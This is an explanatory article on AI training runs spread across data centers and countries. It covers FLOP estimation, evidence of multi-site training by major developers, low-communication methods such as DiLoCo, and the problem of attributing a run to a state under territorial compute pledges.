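# AI training spread across countries and the problem of territorial attribution

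## Training runs, compute and territorial pledges

In AI governance, territorial attribution means assigning the training of a model to the state on whose territory it takes place. For most of the field's history this was simple, because a large model was trained in one data center in one country. Attribution is harder when a developer trains one model at several data centers at once, because they can be in different countries. If a state has promised to forbid very large training runs on its territory, someone must decide whether the promise covers a run that takes place only partly there, and whether a developer can avoid the ban by splitting the run.

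### From random weights to a finished model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that combines them with an input text to predict what comes next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training improves them by repeating one cycle. In the forward pass, the model takes a batch of training text, already split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. A formula then measures how far the predictions were from the real text. The backward pass goes through the model in reverse and calculates, for every weight, which way and how strongly a small change would affect the error. The full list of these values is called the gradient. The program uses it to shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then starts the next batch.

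A large run processes trillions of tokens in this way. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume on any suitable machines, in the same building or elsewhere.

All of that is pre-training, traditionally the longest stage. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on selected examples of the behavior they want, then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers to a problem, some procedure scores them, and further updates make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. "Training run" means the whole sequence, from the first random weights to the finished model.

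### Measuring a run in FLOP

The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. One such operation, an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP. Nobody has to count them one by one, because a simple rule comes close:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, shows where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2. The backward pass has to compute two sets of derivatives, one for the weights and one for the model's intermediate results, and each costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds 4.

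Training a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8×10^9) × (15×10^12) = 7.2×10^23 FLOP, the figure that *UberWeb* (2026) gives for a Llama model of that size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) projected that a model of 1 trillion parameters, which is nearer the scale that worries governments, would need about 26.5 trillion tokens. Training it would therefore take about 1.59×10^26 FLOP, roughly 220 times as much.

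The 6ND rule is approximate because it omits attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to one another. The GPT-3 paper puts attention at typically under 10% of total computation for the models it covers, and *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) found little difference between the rule and a more detailed count. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights on each token, so for them N counts only the active weights. It may matter more to a lawyer that 6ND is calculated rather than measured. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses the formula because the actual amount of computation varies with implementation. Two people counting in good faith could therefore disagree about whether a run near a legal limit exceeds it.

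Reinforcement learning needs its own method of counting compute. For each parameter and token, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 operations for the forward pass that generates the answers, 2 for the forward pass that evaluates them with a reference model, and 6 for the training update, for a total of 10. The two forward passes don't change any weights, so whoever drafts a compute limit has to decide whether to include those 4 operations.

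A compute threshold is an amount of FLOP above which a rule or promise applies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that rules would ideally ban dangerous development directly, but people understand the dangers too poorly to write such rules, so it uses large training runs as a proxy. Computation loosely tracks capability, and an outsider can estimate it before the model exists.

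### Why the chips sat in one building

At a steady 5×10^14 operations a second, one chip would take about 25,000 years to complete a training run of 4×10^26 FLOP. To finish in three months, a developer needs roughly 100,000 such chips working in parallel.

Data parallelism is the technique that matters most here. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes it as training several copies of the model, or replicas, at the same time, each on its own subset of the data, and synchronizing them with one another. Suppose the first replica's batch implies a change of +0.04 to one weight and the second's implies a change of −0.01. Synchronization averages the two, so both replicas raise the weight by 0.015 and are identical again. When replicas of equal batch size do this at every step, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one machine had processed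 all the data together. In some runs a machine or service called the coordinator merges the updates, while in others the replicas exchange them directly.

After the first synchronization, every replica's weights reflect the data that all the others processed, so no part of the finished model was made by a single site. It is still easy to say what share of the arithmetic each site did.

The need to exchange gradients also kept the chips together. A model of 2 trillion parameters, at two bytes per value, has a gradient of 4 terabytes, which a link of 100 gigabits a second needs more than five minutes to carry once. If a training step takes a few seconds, expensive chips at both ends would stand idle nearly all the time. Communication demands are even higher inside a replica, because a model of this size must be split across many chips, which pass intermediate results back and forth within each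 step. Distance adds further delay. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every connection along the way imposes a fixed delay for loading and unloading data, and that light in optical fiber travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Developers therefore connected the chips with very fast specialized networks inside a single cluster.

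Two things now pull the other way. One is a family of low-communication methods, in which replicas synchronize rarely or send compressed updates. The other is electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, about the consumption of 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. It is easier to find that much power in several places than in one. They reserve the term distributed training for a run over distant sites under one directing organization, and decentralized training for a run on computers that many independent parties contribute. (Other writers, Transformer among them, use "decentralized" for both.)

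### Promises about territory

A territorial pledge is a state's promise about the AI training carried out on its territory. No real text offers a good example, so this one is invented: "We will permit no training run of 2×10^26 FLOP or more on our territory." Such a pledge differs from the older idea of a global cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing any AI system above an agreed amount of computation. Under a worldwide ban, the location of the computers does not affect whether a run is lawful. The invented pledge combines a compute threshold with a location, and although there is a formula for calculating a run's compute, there is none for determining where it takes place.

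There are still good reasons for a pledge to specify territory. A state's inspectors can enter a building on its soil, and its courts can order the operator to stop, without any foreign government's consent. A developer cannot move a power substation, although it can copy model weights to the other side of the world in hours. The buildings are also hard to overlook. Transformer describes multi-gigawatt data centers as half the size of Manhattan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists ways to find undeclared data centers, including inspections, documents from suppliers of specialized components, and satellite or aerial images, some of them infrared. It also proposes checking building plans for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

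Attributing a training run by the developer's nationality instead can lead to the wrong country. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk repeats a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. If so, Thailand's inspectors, not China's, could have entered the site.

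*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that training over many smaller clusters makes undeclared computing harder to find. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated, because only around a dozen companies own data centers that could deliver the necessary computation, even over several locations, which is few enough for governments to monitor. This is a fair answer to the worry about secrecy, but it does not resolve attribution. A government may know the owner and address of every chip in a run and still have no rule for deciding whether the run took place in its country.

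### Whether any state has made such a pledge

No government appears to have done so by late November 2026. Several documents from that autumn come close enough in tone to cause confusion.

On September 21 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement, printed in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They ask companies for mandatory testing before release, and ask members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement places no limit on training runs. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) noted that the statement is not binding and that neither the United States nor China was among its 22 endorsers.

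The Paris declaration of November 9 is more detailed. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to common evaluation methods, accountability and incident reporting, and developers promise to keep a means of shutting their models down, even during training. It contains no compute limit and no pledge about territory. The Dutch page lists nine governments, while BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counted six; the United States and China are again missing. The signatories acknowledge, in a sentence that also appears in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), that the development of frontier models crosses national borders. They use this to argue for cooperation in general, but do not say which state should answer for which training run.

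The US government has tended to oppose limits on AI development. In late September President Trump promised that the government would not restrict it, according to Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and the accord he signed with company leaders the same day is voluntary. His November understanding with President Xi concerns human involvement in military decisions, and no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Commerce Department did tighten its chip controls on November 16, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the new rules cover overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. Those rules apply based on who uses the computing power and do not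 limit the size of training runs inside the United States.

Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported that legislators in both the United States and Britain have gone further than their governments. The closest proposal to a territorial halt is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would freeze advanced AI development until a new federal authority had set up standards and reviews, and would permanently ban superintelligent systems. The British bill, summarized in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), defines the systems it targets by what they could do to human authorities, but would also restrict "precursors". It is a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law, and Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers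 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government considers it the wrong approach. Researchers also still discuss a limit as a prospect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, writes of an agreement that "could be crucial" and asks under what conditions states should later relax it.

### A run in five states

A hypothetical training run of 4×10^26 FLOP illustrates the difficulty. Pre-training a model with 2 trillion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens would alone use that much compute. Three countries host the replicas, a fourth hosts the coordinator, and the developer has its headquarters in a fifth.

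| State | Part in the sample run | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% of the computation | 1.6×10^26 |
| B | 35% of the computation | 1.4×10^26 |
| C | 25% of the computation | 1.0×10^26 |
| D | Coordinator | Almost none |
| E | Developer's headquarters | None |

Each figure for A, B and C is a national share, the part of the run's FLOP performed on one state's territory. Under the 6ND rule, a site that processes 40% of the tokens in pre-training performs 40% of the operations. State D's share is close to zero because merging takes only a few operations per weight at each synchronization, while training takes six per weight for every token. Yet every update passes through D, and the people who can start or stop the run may all work in E.

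One could say this run took place in A, which did more than any other state, or in all three states with replicas. One could also make a case for D and for E.

Suppose A, B and C each adopt the invented pledge. The whole run is twice the size the pledge forbids, but no country's share reaches 2×10^26. The developer has hidden nothing and may have published the table above. Whether A, B and C have all kept the pledge depends on whether "run" means the whole computation or only the part inside the border, which the pledge's one sentence does not make clear.

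## Evidence that large runs already use several data centers

The five-state run is invented, but developers have trained single models in more than one data center since at least 2023. Most of the evidence comes from developers' statements about their own runs. Developers confirm that a run used several sites and sometimes explain how the chips exchanged data, but they almost never say where the sites are. NVIDIA has published one measured comparison of training at one site and at two, and analysts have used power records and arithmetic to try to infer what developers don't disclose.

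### One developer or many contributors

Kryś and colleagues arrange training runs in a grid by number of contributing parties and number of locations. xAI trained its Grok 3 model alone and in one place. Their example of distributed training is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained alone but in many places. Their example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, for which many contributors supplied chips in many places. The cell for several parties pooling chips at one location contains only a question mark.

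For attribution, the number of parties matters at least as much as the number of places. In a distributed run, one party chooses the sites, knows what each of them did, and can receive a court order. In a decentralized run, several parties share the work, and perhaps nobody has the full record. Kryś and colleagues add that every decentralized system so far still has some central point, either a server that merges the updates or an organization that assigns the work. The large developers' runs are all distributed, but startups have used decentralized runs to train models of around 10 billion parameters across continents.

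### Google's Gemini models

Google's Gemini Team reported in *Gemini* (2023) that it had trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, in multiple data centers. Google's TPUv4 chips were grouped into SuperPods of 4,096. The chips in each SuperPod divided the model among themselves, and Google used data parallelism between SuperPods. The replicas synchronized at every step, and the team found its existing network fast enough for that. A single Python process directed the entire run, though it was not quite a coordinator because the chips merged the gradients among themselves. This process also had a physical location, which Google did not disclose.

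Thomas Kurian, who heads Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the Gemini training run used several sites with several clusters at each, and that Google does not disclose the number of sites. A later Google paper, *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), states that all Gemini models up to then were trained this way. That is probably too broad, because Google's 2023 report mentions multiple data centers only for Ultra and describes some models as running on a different chip.

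*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the model was trained on several pods of 8,960 newer chips each, "distributed across multiple datacenters" and synchronized at every step, as with the previous generation. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but the system continued on the remaining chips at about 97% of full speed until the failed part recovered. The split of work between data centers can therefore change slightly during a run, so the initial plan would not give each country's exact share.

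No Google document gives the distance between the buildings. Epoch AI estimated the size of the Gemini 2.5 run in a footnote to its study of multi-site training, *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. It assumed that the run used 5×10^25 to 5×10^26 FLOP and lasted 100 days, with chips doing useful work at 30% of their peak speed. One pod would then deliver about 2×10^25 FLOP, so Google would have needed between 2 and 20 pods, drawing 20 to 200 megawatts. That many pods would fit into two to four neighboring buildings, and Epoch AI suspects that Google used such buildings, perhaps all on its campus in New Albany, Ohio. Under these assumptions, Google would not have needed more distant data centers, but it may still have used them.

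*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, identified two regions where Google was building large data centers close together. One is around Columbus, Ohio. The other is on the border of Iowa and Nebraska, where three sites (Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion) are about 15 miles from one another and a fourth, in Lincoln, is about 50 miles away. The analysts expected these four sites to form a one-gigawatt training cluster by 2026, but they did not link the sites to any particular Gemini run. If Google did train a model across all four, the run crossed a state line.

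In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced on X that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, its family of small open models, across four regions of the United States over low-bandwidth networks, using two generations of chips in the same run. The post gives no distances, but regions are much further apart than buildings on a campus. A model of that size is far below the frontier, and Google has become less forthcoming about its larger models. The hardware passage of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions only that training can be distributed over multiple TPU devices, which has been true of every large model for years.

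### OpenAI's clusters and Meta's buildings

In a talk by the GPT-4.5 team, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company needed more compute than any one cluster offered: "We had to go to multicluster training." The web page *GPT 4.5* reproduces parts of the talk in transcript. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* provides weaker evidence. Its only sentence on the hardware attributes the training to "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers", and the plural suggests, but does not establish, that OpenAI used more than one.

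Tootoonchian confirmed that the GPT-4.5 run used several clusters but did not say how far apart they were. A cluster is not necessarily a data center, and two clusters can share a campus. Kryś and colleagues count GPT-4.5 as a run over several data centers, but they note that the distances are not public. It is also unknown whether the clusters were in different countries, and OpenAI has not indicated that they were.

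Meta has disclosed much more about the engineering. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes what the company learned from "scale-across" training, in which a single training job runs in several buildings. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and pre-trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips spread over several. The links between buildings were the bottleneck, because the chips on one side could together send three to eight times as much data as the link could carry. Meta therefore arranged the work so that only 11.3% of traffic passed between buildings.

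Meta placed data parallelism outermost, as Google had, but divided the weights among the machines instead of giving each replica a permanent full copy. Each building stores some of the weights and fetches the others over the link shortly before it needs them, so an inspector who entered one building during such a run would find only part of the model.

Li and colleagues write that the distances between buildings generally range from tens to hundreds of kilometers, and they place the Llama 4 deployment at the lower end. Their measurements are consistent with this, since 99% of messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so those messages can have traveled at most about 17 km. The paper does not name the location or suggest that a border separated the buildings, though one could have.

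Meta plans to go further, because its next models may require millions of chips, more than the grid can power in one place. The regions it would then have to connect may be over 200 km apart. So far the evidence for training over such distances comes from experiments and simulation. Li and colleagues built a testbed from separate clusters, inserted spools of up to 500 km of optical fiber to imitate the distance, and switched off most of the links between two clusters to imitate limited bandwidth. They then searched for the best way to divide the work under each condition, and report training up to 65% faster than with Meta's existing production settings. They considered only methods that leave the mathematical result of training unchanged, which rules out most low-communication training, because approximate methods would make the models harder for their colleagues to develop and debug.

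### Microsoft's network and NVIDIA's measured test

Microsoft has made the largest claims. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* reports that the company opened a data center near Atlanta in October 2025 and connected it to a sister site in Wisconsin, "roughly 700 miles and five states apart" (about 1,100 km). In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the manager Alistair Speirs describes a network of sites supporting one job. The company dedicated 120,000 miles of fiber to this network. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the result the "world's first planet-scale AI superfactory".

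Both sites are in the United States, as are the others that Microsoft plans to connect, so the term "planet-scale" is not evidence of a cross-border run. Despite the claim that the two sites can work together, neither announcement names a model that Microsoft or OpenAI trained across them. In the first announcement, Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". This agrees with the short distances at Meta and with what analysts suspect of Google.

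Microsoft also wants to use the network to distribute pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other work across its sites so that no chips stand idle. A developer could then pre-train a model in Wisconsin and fine-tune it in Atlanta without synchronizing replicas between the two. Because a training run includes the later stages, this run would still have taken place at two sites, but it would only have required copying a checkpoint from one to the other.

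NVIDIA has measured whether a single pre-training job can work across data centers about 1,000 km apart. Its engineers first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in one Oracle data center in Chicago. They then repeated the training with half of the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the two sites and back.

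| | Chicago only | Chicago and Ashburn |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3,072 | 1,536 + 1,536 |
| Round trip between sites | – | 21 milliseconds |
| Share of peak speed spent on the model's arithmetic | 51% | 49% |
| Throughput | 100% | over 96% |

The software limits how much data travels between the two sites. Techniques that need constant exchange stay inside a data center, while the replicas combine their gradients across the sites in three stages. First, the GPUs in each center add up their gradients, leaving each GPU with the local total for one slice of the model. Each GPU then combines its slice with the matching slice from the other center. Finally, the GPUs within each center share the combined slices until all of them have the full result. The link between the sites therefore carries one total per center instead of a separate gradient from every replica. The software also splits this traffic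 into chunks and sends them while the GPUs are still calculating, which hides most of the delay.

This is good evidence that a distance of 1,000 km slows training only slightly, but it has limits. NVIDIA sells the equipment and published the result alongside the software it was promoting. It did not give the test's duration or the link's capacity, and its figures disagree slightly (375 machines with 8 GPUs each would make 3,000, not 3,072). Meta's Llama 4 deployment was also more than thirty times as large as the one in this test. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* still described networks between regions as only beginning to arrive, and warned that two large clusters with a fast link between them do not automatically behave like one. Its example from Google, a new network called Virgo, is meant to make a whole campus work as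 a single system.

### Power as the motive, and Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Developers accept this trouble mainly for want of power in one place, though Microsoft also cites land. Epoch AI took the problem to an extreme and designed a run that would draw 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can supply. (It calls the design "decentralized", although a single company would direct it.)

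American utilities struggle to supply loads of that size. John Ketchum, the head of NextEra, the largest of these utilities, said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Smaller amounts are easier to find because utilities build the grid for peak demand, and much of it sits unused the rest of the time. One gas plant in Maryland, for example, generates 2% of what it could over a year. Epoch AI picked 23 gas plants between Illinois, the East Coast and Georgia, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and described a hypothetical network with a data center beside each plant, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber. It concedes that these particular plants would probably not be ready to give up so much power, and uses them to illustrate what the region could offer.

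Such a system would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could perform 5×10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI assumed that a developer would use all of that compute to pre-train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active at a time, on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI deliberately chose the hardest case, since reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data are easier to spread across sites.

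Everything then depends on how long the exchange of gradients takes compared with the calculation between two exchanges. A developer can lengthen the calculation by processing more tokens per batch, but beyond a certain point, the critical batch size, extra tokens hardly improve the update. Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments that this point lies at about 1.1 billion tokens for so large a dataset. That gives:

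2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

If synchronization may lengthen the run by at most 5%, each exchange has to finish in about 250 milliseconds. At 5 microseconds per kilometer, a signal travels around the 4,800 km ring of fiber in 24 milliseconds, and the switches at the 23 sites add less than 1 millisecond. Sending the data takes most of the time. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Epoch AI assumed each link could carry 6 petabits a second, so the transfer takes about 190 milliseconds and the whole exchange about 220. In practice, the sites could save more time by starting to send data before they finish calculating.

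Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic in 2024. They put the round trip between the American coasts at 43 milliseconds and thought a delay that long would be hard to overcome if replicas synchronize at every step. But 43 milliseconds is less than 1% of an update that takes nearly five seconds. NVIDIA's test also supports Epoch AI on this point, though over a shorter distance.

A network with a capacity of 6 petabits a second would be affordable, even though that is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Laying the fiber underground would cost about $290 million and the optical switches about $120 million. The data center buildings would cost around $90 billion, and the computing racks inside them another $150 billion. The network would therefore add less than 1% to the cost of the buildings alone.

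Epoch AI's method also gives a rough estimate for the much smaller sample run of 4×10^26 FLOP, with its 2 trillion parameters and 33 trillion tokens. If the critical batch size grows with the square root of the dataset, as Epoch AI assumes, it is about 140 million tokens here. A run of 100 days would then have 37 seconds for each update, of which almost 2 could go to synchronization. Sending 32 terabits in that time takes a link of about 18 terabits a second. With batches of 63 million tokens, the largest that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, the link would have to carry about 40 terabits a second, still only a fifth of MAREA's capacity. (For the 10-gigawatt run, the same cable would need almost 6 seconds per exchange, longer than the computation itself.) States A, B and C could therefore host the sample run with ordinary synchronous training if someone built or rented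 very good links between them, since the calculation is the same whether or not the links cross borders.

According to Epoch AI, training across several sites adds points of failure, complicates scheduling and checkpoints, and requires separate permits for each site. Epoch AI also considers a single campus the safer investment, because some future training method might need more communication than long links allow. It expects companies to secure the largest sites they can and to spread a run only when they have no alternative, most likely at scales above 10 gigawatts. Power supply, however, favors smaller sites, because utilities prefer several moderate customers to one enormous one that might go bankrupt, and a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid takes over 55 months to process. A developer weighing these factors would look for its next site at home first, and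 would go abroad if a neighboring country had the power or permits that its own lacked.

### What developers have not disclosed

| Run, test or plan | Kind of evidence | Distance between sites | National border crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Developer's statement | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Gemini 2.5 | Developer's statement | Undisclosed; Epoch AI infers neighboring buildings | Undisclosed; Epoch AI suggests Ohio |
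| Google's Iowa and Nebraska sites | Analysts' inference, no named run | About 15 and 50 miles | No |
| 12-billion-parameter Gemma | Developer's statement | Undisclosed | No, four US regions |
| GPT-4.5 | Developer's statement | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Llama 4 | Developer's statement and measured delays | Probably 10 to 20 km | No sign of one |
| Microsoft's Wisconsin and Atlanta sites | Company's claim of a capability, no named run | About 1,100 km | No |
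| Nemotron-4 340B | Measured experiment | About 1,000 km | No |
| Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run | Design on paper | Ring of 4,800 km | No |

"Undisclosed" in the last column should not raise much suspicion. Google and OpenAI had ordinary reasons to keep these runs within a small area, and there is no hint in the sources that either company used data centers abroad. But outsiders cannot check this, and the published information is getting scarcer, as the change from the Gemini 2.5 report to the Gemini 3 Pro card shows.

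A state with a territorial pledge would most need to know how much of the run's FLOP each site performed. None of the developers has published this figure for any model. They also don't say where the later training stages took place, which could be at a different site from the pre-training and need no special network. The companies must be able to work these figures out. Google knows that it repeated about 0.25% of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run because it suspected faulty chips, and a developer that keeps such records can also tell which building did which part of the training.

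## How training works over slow links

Gemini Ultra, Llama 4 and NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia depended on fast links because the replicas combined their results at every step. Low-communication methods let each replica train alone for tens or hundreds of steps before the next exchange. The best-documented family of these comes from Google and began with DiLoCo in 2023. Its methods let distant sites train one model over links of ordinary capacity, but the training is no longer mathematically equivalent to training in one place.

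### The bottleneck in numbers

Take a model of 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. A full set of gradients then comes to 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the link needs these average speeds:

| Exchange | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 200 gigabytes | 10 seconds | 160 gigabits a second |
| Every 100 steps | 200 gigabytes | 1,000 seconds | 1.6 gigabits a second |
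| Every 100 steps, 4 bits per value | 50 gigabytes | 1,000 seconds | 0.4 gigabits a second |

The table counts only one copy of the data traveling in one direction, while real traffic depends on how the sites exchange it. If eight sites pass data around a ring, for example, each sends 1.75 times the amount shown. The table also assumes the link always runs at full capacity.

The most important assumption is that the data can transfer over the whole 1,000 seconds while the chips keep working. If the chips had to stop until the transfer finished, a link of 1.6 gigabits a second would keep them idle for another 1,000 seconds and double the length of the run. Shortening the pause to 50 seconds would require a link of 32 gigabits a second.

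Distance matters much less than capacity. Light takes about 75 milliseconds to travel through 15,000 km of fiber, or 150 milliseconds for a round trip. That is 1.5% of a 10-second training step, and only 0.015% of the interval between exchanges if sites exchange data every 1,000 seconds. In a ring of eight sites, an exchange takes 14 consecutive transfers, so the delay would total about one second even if every transfer covered 15,000 km. Given equal capacity, two sites on different continents can therefore train together almost as fast as two sites in neighboring states.

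### DiLoCo

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for "Distributed Low-Communication", adapted an idea from federated learning, which trains models on data scattered over many devices.

Every site starts a round with the same weights, θ_old. It trains its replica on its own share of the data for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). Nothing passes between the sites during this time, so the replicas drift apart. After H steps, site i has the weights θ_i, and the sites average how far each of them has moved. For k sites, this average is the outer gradient:

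Δ = (1/k) × [(θ_old − θ_1) + (θ_old − θ_2) + … + (θ_old − θ_k)]

A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights. DiLoCo uses a variant called Nesterov momentum, which in slightly simplified form is:

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × v_new

Here v carries over the updates from earlier rounds, μ sets how slowly their influence fades, and η sets the size of the outer step. All sites then adopt θ_new and begin the next round.

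Suppose one weight starts the round at 0.50, and two sites move it to 0.56 and 0.52. The formula subtracts each site's new weight from the old one, giving −0.06 and −0.02, so their average, Δ, is −0.04. Plain averaging would put the weight at 0.54. If v_old is −0.02, μ is 0.9 and η is 0.8, then v_new is −0.058 and the new weight is about 0.546. This is slightly past the average because earlier rounds pushed the weight in the same direction.

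Ordinary data parallelism is the special case in which the sites exchange updates after every step (H = 1), the inner optimizer is plain gradient descent, and the outer optimizer applies the averaged update unchanged. At the other extreme, the sites exchange only once, at the end of training, which amounts to averaging several finished models.

The main experiment used a small model with 150 million parameters. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, eight workers continued for 64,000 steps and synchronized every 500, for a total of 128 exchanges. The experiment measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of data and computation reached 15.30 and needed 500 times as much communication. A third method, which processed the data in eight times as many small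 updates, did better than both at 14.72 but would have taken eight times as long.

Douillard and colleagues also varied the conditions:

- Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut communication twentyfold and raised perplexity by 2.9%.
- Starting from random weights, without the 24,000 ordinary steps, made perplexity worse by only about 0.1.
- Giving each worker a different kind of text, instead of a random sample, hardly affected the final result.

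The last of these results matters for international runs because it suggests that sites do not need to hold similar data. But the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, which was small even for 2023.

### Streaming DiLoCo

DiLoCo reduces the total data sent, but each exchange still involves the whole model at once, and the chips wait while it happens. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Douillard, Donchev and colleagues made three changes to fix this.

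The sites divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and send them in turn, so the link never has to carry the whole model at once. With two fragments, each training for 100 steps between exchanges (H = 100), the sites synchronize the first at steps 100 and 200, and the second at steps 150 and 250.

Second, the chips keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the merged fragment arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with its own newer version. Delays of up to 10 steps raised the model's error by less than 0.2%, but the paper recommends no more than 5 because longer delays save little more time.

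Third, the sites send each value with 4 bits. One bit holds the sign and three hold an exponent, so every value becomes a positive or negative power of two. The receiving sites add the values at 32-bit precision. This coarse rounding did no visible harm, but leaving out some values did.

The fullest test used a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens. With Streaming DiLoCo, the sites exchanged 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 for ordinary data parallelism, the same factor of 400 as in the table above. Both methods produced the same final error. Streaming DiLoCo scored slightly higher on two of three benchmarks and about two points lower on the third. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, training would have taken about 9 hours with Streaming DiLoCo, compared with 1,097 for the ordinary method.

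Douillard and colleagues also simulated training models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. To keep chips busy 95% of the time, the streaming method needed 1 to 5 gigabits a second across the three sizes, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 respectively. The streaming method's requirement stays nearly flat because a bigger model also takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for the transfer. The simulation ignored the network inside each data center. The largest model they actually trained had 4 billion parameters, and most of the training used two replicas.

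### Decoupled DiLoCo

In both earlier versions, all sites must reach the exchange at the same time, so one broken or slow site delays the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) removed this requirement. The system has independent "learners" and a coordinator, called the syncer. A learner is a group of chips that trains one replica, or several replicas in tight synchronization. The coordinator keeps the shared weights and runs the outer optimizer on ordinary processors rather than AI chips.

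Each learner regularly reports how many steps and tokens it has completed. When a fragment is due, the coordinator waits for a minimum quorum of learners, which can be as small as one, to report. If there is time to spare, it then waits through a short "grace window" so that slower learners can contribute too. It collects the fragment from the learners that reported, merges the versions and sends the result back. Learners keep training throughout. A learner that has failed gets a weight of zero in the merge until it returns, and after a long absence it copies its model weights from a healthy learner.

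Learners that run at different speeds should not count equally. The coordinator gives each one the weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Both numbers cover the period since the learner's last update of that fragment. If states A, B and C in the sample run use equal batches and differ only in how many steps they complete, their weights in the merger match their shares of the computation: 40%, 35% and 25%. If they complete the same number of steps and differ only in batch size, the weights are about 46%, 36% and 18%. A site's influence on the shared model can therefore differ from its share of the computation.

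For most of the model, the changes from different learners point in almost perpendicular directions, so a plain average of eight of them is only about a third as long as each one. To correct for this, Decoupled DiLoCo averages the lengths and directions separately when merging the changes.

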